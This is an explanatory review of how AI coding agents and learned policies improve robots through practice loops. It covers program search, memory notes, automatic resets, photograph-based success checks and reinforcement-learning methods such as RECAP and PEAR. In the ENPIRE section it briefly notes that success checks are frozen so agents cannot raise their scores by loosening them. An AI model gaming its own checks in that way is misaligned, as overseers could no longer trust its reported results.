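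RHO's frozen code succeeded in 70.0% of 700 held-out trials on these tasks. CaP-Agent0 reached 68.29% with up to 66 model calls per attempt. The 12-trial gap is small enough to be chance, so RHO matched the earlier agent without making the robot wait for a model. CaP-Agent0 drops to 24% if it has to write its program in one go. On the project's web page, Elmaaroufi and colleagues report that a single coding agent without the evolutionary search reached 30%. On LIBERO-PRO, RHO's code succeeded in 45.0% of tests, against 18.17% for CaP-Agent0.

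RHO's code almost never fitted a nut over a peg, a task that Elmaaroufi and colleagues call an open challenge. ASPIRE, using Claude Opus 5.5, has since done it in all 100 held-out trials.

*Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led study of more than 470,000 simulated rollouts, measured how much longer tasks take when the robot consults the model while working. On tasks that require memory, programs written beforehand finished in 31 to 35 seconds, while designs that called the model during the attempt took 43 to 327 seconds. The prewritten programs also succeeded more often than designs in which the model chose each subgoal as the robot worked. A prewritten program can still react to what happens, for example by checking the gripper and trying again. Programs with such checks did far better than those that ran a fixed sequence.

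Revision before the test brought most of its benefit within four rounds, and the benefit levelled off by the eighth. Continuing to 16 or 32 rounds changed the success rate by only about one percentage point. Lai and colleagues also found that edits that weren't checked first could lower test success on RoboDojo.

Frozen code fails in situations that its programmer, human or machine, did not foresee. In one compromise from Lai and colleagues' study, the program calls the model only when it detects a failure. RHO can also improve a system that keeps its model running. In a separate simulated benchmark, it rewrote the model's prompts and tools. Success on held-out tasks rose from 23.5% to 44.3%, and tool calls fell by 27%.

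### Learning by memory alone

In SimplEvo, the only thing that changes is text. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot directly, choosing the next few positions of the arms from camera images and the robot's own joint readings. Before any practice, the model watches one demonstration and writes down the stages of the task and what the finished scene should look like. It then makes up to 15 practice attempts and revises a second set of notes after each:

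$$M_k = F(M_{k-1},\, \xi_k,\, r_k).$$

Here $F$ is the frozen model, $M_k$ the notes after attempt $k$, $\xi_k$ the record of that attempt and $r_k$ its result. The notes can't exceed 32 kilobytes, so the model must drop or condense old material. After practice the notes stay fixed, and the model reads them at the start of each test.

Yao and colleagues tested this on EBench, a set of 26 simulated tasks for a two-armed mobile robot. With only its notes from the demonstration, the model had a 46.7% success rate over 510 test scenes. Adding the notes it wrote after practising raised this to 81.7%. On the tasks that needed the most precision, success rose from 11.3% to 82.5%.

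None of the practice scenes appeared in the test, though seven tasks kept the same object layout and changed other things. Memorised positions can't explain the whole gain. On the 15 tasks that had both familiar and new layouts, the model succeeded in 83.1% of attempts on familiar layouts and 87.5% on new ones. Its notes were mostly about the order of steps, how to tell when a step was done, and how to recover from mistakes.

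The notes also helped other models. After reading GPT-6 Astra's notes, Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 23.8% to 53.8%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 0.8% to only 13.1%. In some attempts, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash closed the gripper just to the width of the object, so the gripper didn't squeeze it. GPT-6 Astra habitually closes the gripper all the way, but its notes didn't mention this.

Memory was much less useful when the model used a VLA to carry out the movements. On four high-precision tasks, the notes raised success from 22.5% to 25.0% with a VLA and from 15.0% to 47.5% when the model moved the arms itself. Notes can correct the model's own commands but not the way a frozen VLA closes the robot's hand. The scores also leave out the effect of the model's delays, because the simulator pauses while the model computes and a real robot's surroundings would not.

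In *EmbodiedEvo*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra one practice scene for each RoboDojo task and had it save "Skills", or reusable code routines, and "Lessons", or written advice on what to check and what tends to fail. New copies of the agent then worked in unseen scenes. They could not change these files but could still write new code during each attempt. In paired tests on the same scenes, success rose from 8.50% to 30.17%.

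In tic-tac-toe, the agent without stored experience lifted an empty gripper twice and used a third of its allowed actions before picking up its first ring. The agent with stored experience had a routine for pinching the rim, and in one test it picked up its first ring within 38 actions. Contact-heavy tasks remained difficult, and no agent inserted a key.

Summarising the practice mainly saved money. Li and colleagues also gave agents the full record of the practice session, and those agents succeeded 29.78% of the time, almost as often as agents given the Skills and Lessons, but the Skills and Lessons cut running costs by 53.0%. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained nothing from files it had written itself, but its success rate rose from 3.17% to 12.03% with files written by GPT-6 Astra. It could follow good advice but had failed to produce it from its own practice, which counts against the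 idea that any model in such a loop will improve itself.

### Choosing which experiment to run

Practice takes time, and an agent can waste it on small variations of the same idea. Song, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedRSI*, choose each experiment by how much it should reveal for its cost. The system keeps a list of hypotheses, each of which says that a certain change to the code or to a skill will help. It tests a change by comparing attempts that start from the same conditions. Let $q_i$ be the current probability that change $i$ helps more often than not. The total uncertainty is

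$$H = \sum_i h(q_i), \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

A change with $q = 0.5$ adds 1 to this sum, and a change with $q = 0.9$ adds only about 0.47. For each possible experiment $t$, the system estimates $G(t)$, the expected fall in uncertainty, and $C(t)$, a measure of the time, computing and resets required. It runs the experiment with the highest $G(t)/C(t)$, so it retests a change that almost certainly works only if $C(t)$ is low.

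After 50 simulated attempts, the system succeeded in 72.9% of tests, compared with 27.1% for a version that chose its experiments at random. Random choice is a weak baseline. ASPIRE's agents already choose their next repair by reading a trace of the last failure, and a comparison with that method would better show whether the formula is worth using.

The vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the robot stays frozen, while the system keeps code, skills and a memory of past experiments. The only network it trains is a small one that selects what to retain in memory. Practice and tests used different random starting conditions. On the hardest group of RoboCasa365 tasks, which were not part of the VLA's original training, the robot succeeded 71.3% of the time when the system revised both code and skills, compared with 55.6% when it revised only skills.

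Song and colleagues then put the finished system on a real arm, without further revision. Average success over five tasks was 71.3%, against 46.0% for the VLA alone. Much of that difference came from one task, in which the robot had to push out the poker chip whose value times five equals 100. Success on that task rose from 10% to 90%, probably because the language model could do the arithmetic. On the other four tasks, the average rose from 55.0% to 66.7%. The comparison also lacks a version with the language model but without the learned code and skills, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning.

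The RSI in the system's name stands for recursive self-improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that several groups now use the term for loops that revise the code or memory around a frozen model.

### Practice on real arms

In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the loop on two real robot arms. One coding agent, called the researcher, decides what to try and when to abandon an approach. Another, called the engineer, writes the code, runs it on the arms and reports back. The agents had to work out the camera calibration and the control routines themselves. The language model stays frozen, but the system keeps facts about the workspace, a record of failed approaches and the working code.

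The first success took from 1.5 hours for collecting blocks in a bowl to 45 hours for pushing a T-shaped block into position. Further practice improved performance. The time to build a five-block tower and take it apart fell from 285 to 156 seconds, and the success rate rose from 88.7% to 98.7% between two later stages.

Some faults were in the measurement. In tic-tac-toe, the program rejected a correctly placed ring because its vision code had merged two touching rings into one and calculated an error of 80.6 millimetres. The engineer looked at the photograph, saw five rings where the log listed four, and rewrote the detector. The new detector calculated an error of 5.7 millimetres from the same photograph. Without the photograph, the agent might have spent hours adjusting an arm movement that already worked.

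The main result is an average success rate of 91.1% on eight real tasks. Wang and colleagues calculated it from all the recorded attempts during development, across many versions of each program, so it is not a held-out test of the final code. The average also includes plugging in an Ethernet cable. After ten days of work, a program alone had failed at this task in all four recorded attempts, but the robot succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts when GPT-6 Astra made decisions between the movements.

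For the other seven tasks, the finished programs run without the language model and are much faster than an agent that writes code during the task. Such an agent took 13.7 minutes to build and dismantle the tower, including 10.6 minutes of thinking, while the finished program took about 3 minutes.

Two experiments in simulation help explain what makes the loop work. In the first, an agent revised its programs five times on four tasks, and the final programs were tested on held-out layouts. When the agent's feedback was little more than whether each attempt succeeded, the programs worked in 15.3% of tests. With video and a record of the joint movements, they worked in 54.2%. This supports ASPIRE's use of detailed traces, although Wang and colleagues ran only one session for each task and type of feedback. In the second experiment, a library of skills from earlier tasks raised average success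 on eight new tasks from 21.3% to 40.0%, but three of the eight did not improve.

PyRUA-REAL's frozen programs also scored 84.4% on the 42 simulated tasks of RoboDojo, against 50.35% for PyRUA-Lean, a related system that writes code during the task. The paper is inconsistent about this result. Its introduction gives 84.82%, and its text lists 74.00%, 56.00% and 41.17% for three of the five equally weighted groups of tasks. Even with perfect scores on the other two groups, the overall average would be only 74.2%. An appendix table gives different group scores. The 84.4% should be treated with caution until Wang and colleagues explain these discrepancies.

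People still helped at times. In one simulated task, progress resumed after a person suggested a vision model the agent had overlooked. In another case, a person cleared up a false contact signal that the agent kept steering around. When nobody was available, the agent working with a stack of disks learned to push the ones it couldn't grasp into easier positions, and it later did the same with the tic-tac-toe pieces.

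## How can the loop run on physical robots?

Running the loop on real arms, as PyRUA-REAL did, means giving up the simulator's automatic resets and exact success checks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* contrasts physical trials with ordinary software, where the tests usually come with the code and are easy to repeat.

Attempts on real robots are also slow. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that Eureka could draw on thousands of simulated attempts a minute. In *Tether* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a real arm left to practise by itself made one attempt every 48 seconds.

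Two attempts that start the same way can end differently because friction, the arm's response and the way an object slides vary between trials and between robots. A policy's movements also change what its cameras record next. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of robots for endoscopy, an idea that had looked plausible failed in a physical trial. Such ideas can fail because of contact and delay when the earlier data include neither.

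### Building the test first

ENPIRE, published in June 2026 by researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, runs the loop on eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. Agents and people first build a way to test policies. The agents then search without human help for a policy that passes.

In one task, the robot has to push a pin into a hole in a pin box. Xiao and colleagues say in one place that the hole is 4 millimetres in diameter and in another that it has 4 millimetres of clearance, which would make the task much easier.

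The first stage starts with safety limits on where and how the arms may move. Crossing a limit ends the attempt as a failure and triggers a reset. The stations also cap the gripper's force, so the robot stalls instead of breaking something when a pin hits the rim of the hole.

The next step is to build the success check. A person records a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and sets targets for the check's speed, precision (the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded) and recall (the share of real successes that it accepts). The agent writes a checking program, tries it on the recordings and revises it. For pin insertion, the finished check combines three kinds of evidence: whether the camera shows the pin tip lined up with the hole, how deep the pin has gone according to the arm's joint positions, and how much force is acting on the arm. With the camera alone, the check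 might accept a pin that is only resting on the rim.

To check whether a zip tie was threaded, the agent wrote a program that uses two cameras, because from one angle the strap can seem to pass through the head when it doesn't. The agent could study the program's mistakes on a held-out set of labelled snapshots, but it could not train on those snapshots or change how the score was calculated. The finished program takes less than 150 milliseconds. Xiao and colleagues do not report its error rate.

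The agent also writes the reset routine, using existing tools that find objects in images, track their positions and plan collision-free movements. Before each attempt to insert a pin, the routine picks up the pin, turns it to a suitable angle and holds it above the hole. To reset a graphics card, it finds the card and its slot, pulls the card out, checks the gripper's force readings to confirm a firm grip, and moves the card to a waiting position. The routine can also vary the starting positions so the policy doesn't practise from just one. Starting just before the insertion, which is the hardest part, gives the policy more useful practice per hour, but the success rate then covers only the insertion because the reset routine has already picked up the object.

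After people assess the agent's work and have it make corrections, ENPIRE freezes the limits, the check and the reset routine. Agents can call these but not edit them, so they can't raise their scores by loosening the check, but any error in the check also remains. Dong and colleagues note that a reset routine written in advance takes few resources to run but works only in the scenes it was written for.

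### Searching for a policy

In the second stage, each agent receives the task and a small codebase for training policies, and it may edit the code freely. It has unrestricted internet access and reads research papers for ideas. It can write the policy as a program, train a neural network by imitation or reinforcement learning, or combine these methods. It then runs attempts on its own station and studies the videos, arm movements and scores. Each batch of attempts goes into a separate folder, so the agent can tell which change produced which result.

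The agents share their work through Git, a version-control system that software teams use to exchange and merge code. Each agent works on its own branch, a separate line of changes to the same code, and can copy successful changes from other branches. Xiao and colleagues describe this borrowing as spontaneous, but their prompt told every agent to "actively monitor other branches" and use what it found. Adding stations shortens the search but uses more tokens.

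A chart on NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page shows 86 ideas that the agents tried for pin insertion. A few of them account for most of the progress. One idea, adding a term to the training objective that keeps a policy close to the demonstrated movements during reinforcement learning, raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Mixing demonstrations into the reinforcement learning data added 3.8 points, an adjustment for the arm's controller added 1.3, and a smaller training batch added 0.9. The training code keeps a store of human demonstrations, so people contributed to the result even though they took no part in the search.

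A second version of the chart also labels a gain of 12.5 points "Re-evaluate". If this means that the agents retested an existing policy, retesting moved the score more than any labelled change in method did.

### Which tasks the agents solved

Xiao and colleagues focused on four real-world tasks: inserting a pin, pushing a T-shaped block onto a target outline (Push-T), seating a graphics card in its slot, and cutting the tail off a zip tie. They compared three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. Codex did best in most cases, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*.

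All three agents solved Push-T in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot. In simulation, Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. In both settings, the agents wrote programs using vision and movement functions and did not train a neural network. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to physics that varies from trial to trial, and for later tasks they encouraged the agents to combine programs with trained networks. Three agents on one task are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to choose an agent by its performance in simulation.

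The results depended on the harness as well as the model. On an easier version of the real Push-T task, Opus 4.7 was less efficient in the Codex harness than in Claude Code. Direct access to images also helped. Codex had its first success after 55 minutes when it could view images directly, 72 minutes when it could not view them, and 99 minutes when it had to ask a separate vision model about them. When the agent could not view images, it could still use other logged signals and write code to extract measurements from the images. The calls to the vision model took more time than they saved.

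The agents also found a way to combine a program with a VLA. In simulated kitchens, the VLA did better when ordinary motion planning first moved the gripper to a point above the object. On the real robot, the agent used the same approach to pick up the scissors before cutting the zip tie.

### What a 99% success rate means here

Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. The project page calls this "99% pass@8", which means that the robot completed the task within eight tries. If each try succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in eight would be

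$$P = 1 - (1-p)^8.$$

Setting $P = 0.99$ gives $p \approx 0.44$. A policy that failed more than half of its individual tries could therefore score 99%.

The real tries are not independent, as Xiao and colleagues stress. The policy observes each failure before trying again, so the score also reflects its ability to recover. If it corrects its aim well after a miss, its first-try rate could be below 44%. If a miss leaves the pin crooked in the gripper and makes the next try harder, the first-try rate would have to be higher. Xiao and colleagues do not give a first-try rate, so the 99% can't be compared directly with success rates for single attempts. Retrying is reasonable when a miss wastes only a few seconds, but much less so when it can damage the part.

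For pin insertion, the agents had a stricter target of 50 successful episodes in a row. A policy that succeeds in a fraction $s$ of episodes passes a given set of 50 with probability $s^{50}$, which is about 0.5% at $s = 0.90$ and about 60% at $s = 0.99$. An agent that keeps testing will eventually get 50 successes in a row by chance, but this would take about 1,930 episodes on average with a 90% policy, compared with about 65 with a 99% policy. The target therefore rules out most mediocre policies, though a 94% policy would still pass a given set about 5% of the time.

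These figures apply to whole episodes. If each episode allows eight tries, as the definition of success suggests, a policy that succeeds in 44% of independent tries would also have about a 60% chance of passing. Passing also depends on the accuracy of the success check. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of good insertions, even a perfect policy would pass only about 60% of the time.

### Passing lessons to a new task

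After the pin experiments, Xiao and colleagues asked the agents to write a summary of how their training methods had developed. They then removed the earlier recordings, logs and trained networks, and gave the summary to agents starting the graphics card task. Only the written summary could carry anything over from the first task to the second.

Xiao and colleagues say the new agents achieved "a high success rate", but give no figure and no comparison with agents that lacked the summary. *SEAR* (2026), a later study of robot agents that learn from experience, lists ENPIRE's evidence of generalisation as only "qualitative". ASPIRE's experiment with three selected skills is better evidence that written lessons can help on a real robot, because it compared agents with and without each skill.

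### Undoing the last attempt

ENPIRE's resets depend on code written for each task. An older approach is to train a second policy to undo what the first one did. *SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, trains both policies at once, so one learns to move an object into a bin while the other learns to take it out.

In *RoboClaw*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to tidying a dressing table. For each of four tasks, they trained one VLA to do it and another to reverse it. They made the reverse tasks easier, since a robot that can't yet do the forward task needs a reliable way to get back to the start. The reverse policies succeeded in 36 to 43 of 50 trials, depending on the task, or 78% overall. Without retries, a robot with that success rate would average three or four successful resets before a failure.

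This was still reliable enough to collect useful practice data. Over five rounds of data collection, success at inserting a lipstick into a narrow slot rose from 2 to 23 of 50 trials, and success at placing a bottle of lotion rose from 21 to 43. Collecting the same amount of data by hand took about 2.2 times as much human time. The main difficulty was failures that left neither the forward policy nor its partner with a suitable starting point. When the gripper closed on nothing, the robot could try again, but when it knocked the bottle over in early rounds, a person often had to set it upright. The system later gained separate recovery policies for such cases.

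Longer tasks can fail in more places, and each result needs a different reset. For example, a robot that has to open a drawer, put a lemon inside and close the drawer may stop with the drawer shut and the lemon on the table, with the drawer open and the lemon still outside, or with the lemon inside and the drawer open. *AutoEval* (2025), a system for testing robot policies without supervision, trains one reset policy for each task. This approach works best when attempts end in only a few ways.

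*From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead plans each reset when it is needed. Every two seconds during an attempt, its system, HALTER, uses depth cameras to record which objects are on, in or under others. If a lemon is shut in a drawer, the record still places it there, even though the cameras can't see it. A language model compares the record with the desired starting state and chooses a sequence from a library of learned skills, such as opening the drawer, returning the lemon to its plate and closing the drawer. HALTER checks the scene after every skill and again at the end, and calls a person if a check fails.

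On four tasks, HALTER restored the scene in 76% of 100 episodes, compared with 52% for AutoEval's method. The gap was much larger on three new tasks with the same objects but different goals, where HALTER succeeded in 74.7% of episodes and AutoEval's method in 1.3%. HALTER could reorder its skills, whereas a policy trained on one reset sequence could not produce another. HALTER was still limited by the skills it had, and restored the scene only 48% of the time on the task with the longest resets, which involved a stock pot.

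Using HALTER to reset the scene takes less human time but makes each episode longer. An episode took 121 seconds with HALTER and 53 seconds when a person reset the scene, but the estimated human time for 100 episodes fell from 88 to 24 minutes. HALTER's final judgement of whether the scene had been properly reset was correct in 91% of episodes.

### Practising whatever the scene allows

A robot that could restore any scene might already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, argue. Their system, FIND, leaves the scene as it is and looks for another task to practise. They gave it eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. After each attempt, a vision-language model looks at the table and identifies which tasks are possible. FIND then favours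 those that the robot has recently done badly. If $\hat p_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at task $i$, and $F$ is the set of possible tasks, then FIND chooses task $i$ from $F$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in F} w_j}, \qquad w_i = \max(\varepsilon,\, 1 - \hat p_i).$$

Suppose the robot can either close the drawer, which succeeds 80% of the time, or put a cube in a bowl, which succeeds 40% of the time. The weights are 0.2 and 0.6, so it practises the cube task three times out of four. The small minimum weight $\varepsilon$ ensures that the robot still sometimes practises well-learned tasks, so the system can detect a drop in performance.

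With this practice, average success over the eight tasks, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9% across five runs. In one six-hour run, the robot went at most 48 minutes without help. Of the 30 times a person had to step in, 21 followed the robot dropping an object in an awkward position, seven involved objects that were hard to separate, and two involved objects out of reach.

Liang and colleagues used the same idea in Tether. Their arm moved a toy pineapple and a bowl between a table and a shelf, and sometimes put the pineapple in the bowl. They chose the tasks so that even a common failure, such as dropping the pineapple on the table, left a task the arm could attempt next. Ten human demonstrations of each task were enough to start. For each attempt, the system picks a demonstration that resembles the current scene and adjusts the recorded movement to fit the objects' new positions.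 Over four sessions totaling about 26 hours, the arm succeeded in 1,085 of 1,946 attempts.

Most of the interventions occurred because the bowl landed upside down and the arm could not normally turn it upright. Twice, the arm happened to squeeze the bowl against the shelf and flip it upright.

| System | How the next attempt starts | Attempts | Human interventions | Interventions per 100 attempts |
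|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALTER | The system plans a reset | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| FIND | The system chooses a possible task | 456 | 30 | 6.6 |
| Tether | The system chooses a possible task | 1,946 | 5 | 0.26 |

The tasks were too different for the table to show which method is best. HALTER had to return to one specified starting state after multi-step attempts, while Tether could continue from almost any arrangement of two objects. Training can use varied starting states, but a fair comparison of two policies needs similar ones, so HALTER's kind of reset is more useful for testing. Choosing another task also works only if one task can start where another ends. No task reverses the cutting of a zip tie, so a robot practising with scissors needs a supply of new ties and a way to put them in place.

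### Judging an attempt from photographs

FIND and Tether both ask a vision-language model to compare photographs from before and after an attempt. This avoids the separate check that ENPIRE's agents write for every task, but the model's judgment depends on what the photographs show. Fang and colleagues tested five models on 100 pairs of photographs. GPT-5.6 Terra judged all 100 correctly, and the others judged 95 to 98. Even a perfect score on 100 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

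Liang and colleagues compared the judgements of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, with human labels for all 1,946 of Tether's attempts. When the model labelled an attempt a success, it was right 98.4% of the time, but it missed about one in ten real successes. The researchers preferred this balance because a missed success only wastes an attempt, while a failure labelled as a success becomes a bad example in the training data.

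Other tests have produced much worse results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites FailBench, a benchmark on which the best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing would score 0.5. Liang and colleagues suggest that their own results were better because they used several cameras that covered the whole scene and a model trained for robotics. A camera check that works well on one table therefore needs new tests before a loop uses it elsewhere.

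## How does a robot's neural network learn from its own attempts?

Recorded attempts can also be used to retrain the neural network that controls the robot, called its policy. The robot runs its current policy, and a person or program labels each attempt. Training then adjusts the network's weights to fit the labelled attempts, and the robot continues with the new weights.

The simplest method keeps the successful attempts and trains the network to imitate them. If an arm opens a drawer in 12 of 20 attempts, the recordings of those 12 become new training data. The method discards the eight failures, although they contain the mistakes the robot most needs to avoid. It also gives a success in which the gripper fumbled for ten seconds the same weight as a clean pull, so the network learns to imitate the fumbling.

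Google DeepMind's 2023 system RoboCat ran an early version of the cycle. People demonstrated a new task, and a copy of the model was trained on the demonstrations and then practised the task. The practice data was added to the training data for the next general model. *RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a 2024 system, as autonomous practice guided by a vision-language model.

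### Labelling actions instead of attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π*0.6*, 2025) developed RECAP, a method that lets a robot learn from its failures and separate good moments from bad ones within an attempt. They used it to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

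A person first marks each attempt as a success or a failure. RECAP turns this mark into a reward $r_t$ for every time step: $-1$ while the attempt continues, $0$ at a successful end and a large penalty at a failed one. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. When the robot is on course to succeed, $V$ is roughly minus the number of steps left. RECAP then calculates the advantage of the action at time $t$ by looking 50 steps ahead:

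$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$. Suppose $V$ predicts 300 more steps to open the drawer, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The robot has spent 50 steps and come 80 steps closer, so the advantage is $-50 - 220 + 300 = 30$. If the gripper slips and the prediction rises to 320, the advantage is $-50 - 320 + 300 = -70$.

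An action gets the label $I_t = 1$ if $A_t$ exceeds a threshold, and $0$ otherwise. The policy receives this label as text in its input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and trains on all the data by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_t$ the recorded action, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \cdot)$ the probability the policy gives that action. The first term trains the policy to predict actions without the label, and the second with it. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, although in practice Amin and colleagues left the label out 30% of the time. When the trained policy runs on the robot, its input always contains the positive label, so it favours the kinds of action that did better than expected. In theory, if the advantages are accurate,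 the resulting policy is at least as good as the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data.

The threshold determines what the robot improves. For most tasks, Amin and colleagues set it so that about 40% of the new data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% did, which favours the fastest progress.

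### How much RECAP gained, and how much people helped

The tasks were folding laundry, making a double espresso on a commercial machine, and assembling, labelling and stacking cardboard boxes in a factory. The researchers compared the results with those of the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task. Adding data from the robot's own work more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policy succeeded in about 90% or more of attempts on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

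Physical Intelligence's post *π*0.6* (2025) compares the method to learning a trade through instruction, coaching and practice. The coaching came from operators who watched some of the attempts and took over when the robot went wrong. RECAP labels all their corrections as positive, which assumes that the operators always act well. In each of two rounds of box assembly, the robots made 600 attempts alone and 360 in which an operator intervened. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

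Nobody corrected the robot during the T-shirts and shorts task, yet two rounds of 300 attempts still increased successes per hour by 50%, so the method doesn't depend on corrections. In another test without corrections, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

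Amin and colleagues also used two established reinforcement learning methods to train policies on the same data as the final T-shirt policy, and both methods did much worse than RECAP. The labels therefore seem to matter as well as the extra data. But people still judged every attempt and reset the scene. RECAP also explores little beyond the random variation in its policy and what operators show it, so a robot that never comes close to succeeding would have few good actions to reinforce.

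### Predicting the steps left

Google DeepMind had already tried a way to do without a person's mark on every attempt. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, describe a project that finished in April 2024, well before RECAP. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on demonstrations to predict two things: the next action, and how many steps remained until the robot reached its goal. If $d(o, g)$ is the predicted number of steps from observation $o$ to goal $g$, the reward for an action is

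$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g).$$

An action that brings the goal three steps closer earns 3. Over an attempt, these rewards add up to the drop in $d$ from start to finish, so moving back and forth earns nothing. When $d$ falls below a very small number of steps, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it.

In one task, a two-armed robot had to push a peg into a socket. The predicted number of steps rose when the robot dropped the peg and fell when it had a chance to pick it up properly. A person would normally have to write a reward this detailed, but here it came from the demonstrations.

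The policy can also become more efficient than the people it learned from. Ghasemipour and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated point that had to reach a target. In the demonstrations, the point always detoured through five waypoints. A policy trained by imitation copied the detours, but practice with the predicted reward quickly produced almost direct routes.

On LanguageTable, a benchmark in which an arm pushes blocks around a table, using 10% more robot time for practice after the initial demonstrations raised the success rate from 45% to 75%. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. Ghasemipour and colleagues also report that robots learned skills well beyond the demonstrated behaviour, and attribute this to combining practice with a model pretrained on web data.

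One person could supervise several robots, ending an attempt by hand if a station got into a bad state. The system calculates rewards with a frozen copy of the model. As with ENPIRE's frozen success check, practice can't make the scoring more lenient, but any errors in it remain. RECAP retrains its value function after each round on attempts that people have judged, which may correct such errors.

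### Training the general model itself

Dong and colleagues treat a VLA as a tool when a larger model calls it, so training that VLA changes the harness but not the foundation model. PEAR, a training system from November 2026, updates the foundation model itself.

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes using PEAR to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that also answers questions and writes code. In each round of a task, the model looks at the camera images, reasons in text and outputs how far to move and turn the gripper. Ordinary control software then works out the joint angles and moves the arm. The model works without demonstrations, a skill library or separate vision tools.

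Its only reward is $R = 1$ if the simulator reports success and $R = 0$ otherwise. PEAR runs eight attempts from the same starting state and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of the eight and $s$ their standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, each success gets about $+1.7$ and each failure about $-0.6$. Training then makes all the text of the successful attempts more likely, both reasoning and movements, and all the text of the failed ones less likely. This is cruder than RECAP's labels, since a good grasp in a failed attempt counts against the model. PEAR compensates with volume. Its 340 training steps used about 350,000 attempts, which would take more than six months of non-stop practice on one real arm at Tether's pace.

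If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Qwen3.8-27B at first succeeded in about 2% of attempts on three of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. If every attempt had that chance of success, about 15% of sets of eight attempts would include a success. On the fourth group, which has longer tasks, the success rate was 0.4%, so only about 3% of sets would include one. Tang and colleagues therefore left the long tasks out at first. Training on the other three groups raised success on the long tasks to 39.0%, which was enough to start training on them as well, and their success rate eventually reached 53.2%.

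Across all of LIBERO, success rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% at its highest reasoning setting, and $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, scored 96.9% after training on demonstrations of every task. But when the instruction asked for a different task in a familiar scene, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded only 0.75% of the time because it tended to repeat the task it had learned there, while PEAR's model succeeded 57.4% of the time. The VLA still did better when only the instruction's wording or the objects' appearance changed.

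Tang and colleagues then trained the model on two simulated RoboDojo tasks with a two-armed robot and tested it on a different, real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, compared with 7 for a version trained only on LIBERO and none for the original model. The final model's 60% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 75%. The robot and the physical setting were new to it, but it had practised both tasks, picking up an object and lining up blocks with a set square, in simulation.

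Transfer to new tasks was uneven. On 120 tabletop tasks in a third simulator, success rose from 5.4% to 37.3%. On the full RoboDojo suite, the model succeeded in only 21 of 540 attempts, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised. In 370 attempts, the record of images and reasoning filled the model's context window before it finished the task. The model also depends on long reasoning. At a low reasoning setting, the LIBERO-trained version's success rate fell to 21.9%. At the high setting, the final model takes about 4.3 seconds per movement on a fast data-centre processor.

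### RoboEvo²: turning repairs into training data

RoboEvo² combines a trained policy with the program repair used in ASPIRE. A coding agent, GPT-6 Astra, writes a program that corrects the robot's mistakes, whereas in RECAP an operator corrects them.

Each round starts with the current policy attempting a set of tasks. For every failure, the agent examines the camera images and the actions, looks up earlier repairs in its memory, and tries three approaches in parallel. The first uses only programs built from stored skills. The second also gives the agent a human demonstration from the existing data. The third lets a program hand part of the task to the policy, for example by moving the gripper near a mug and then having the policy grasp it. The simulator either replays the policy's actions to recreate the moment of failure or restarts the task. If more than one approach succeeds, the system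 keeps the smoothest movement.

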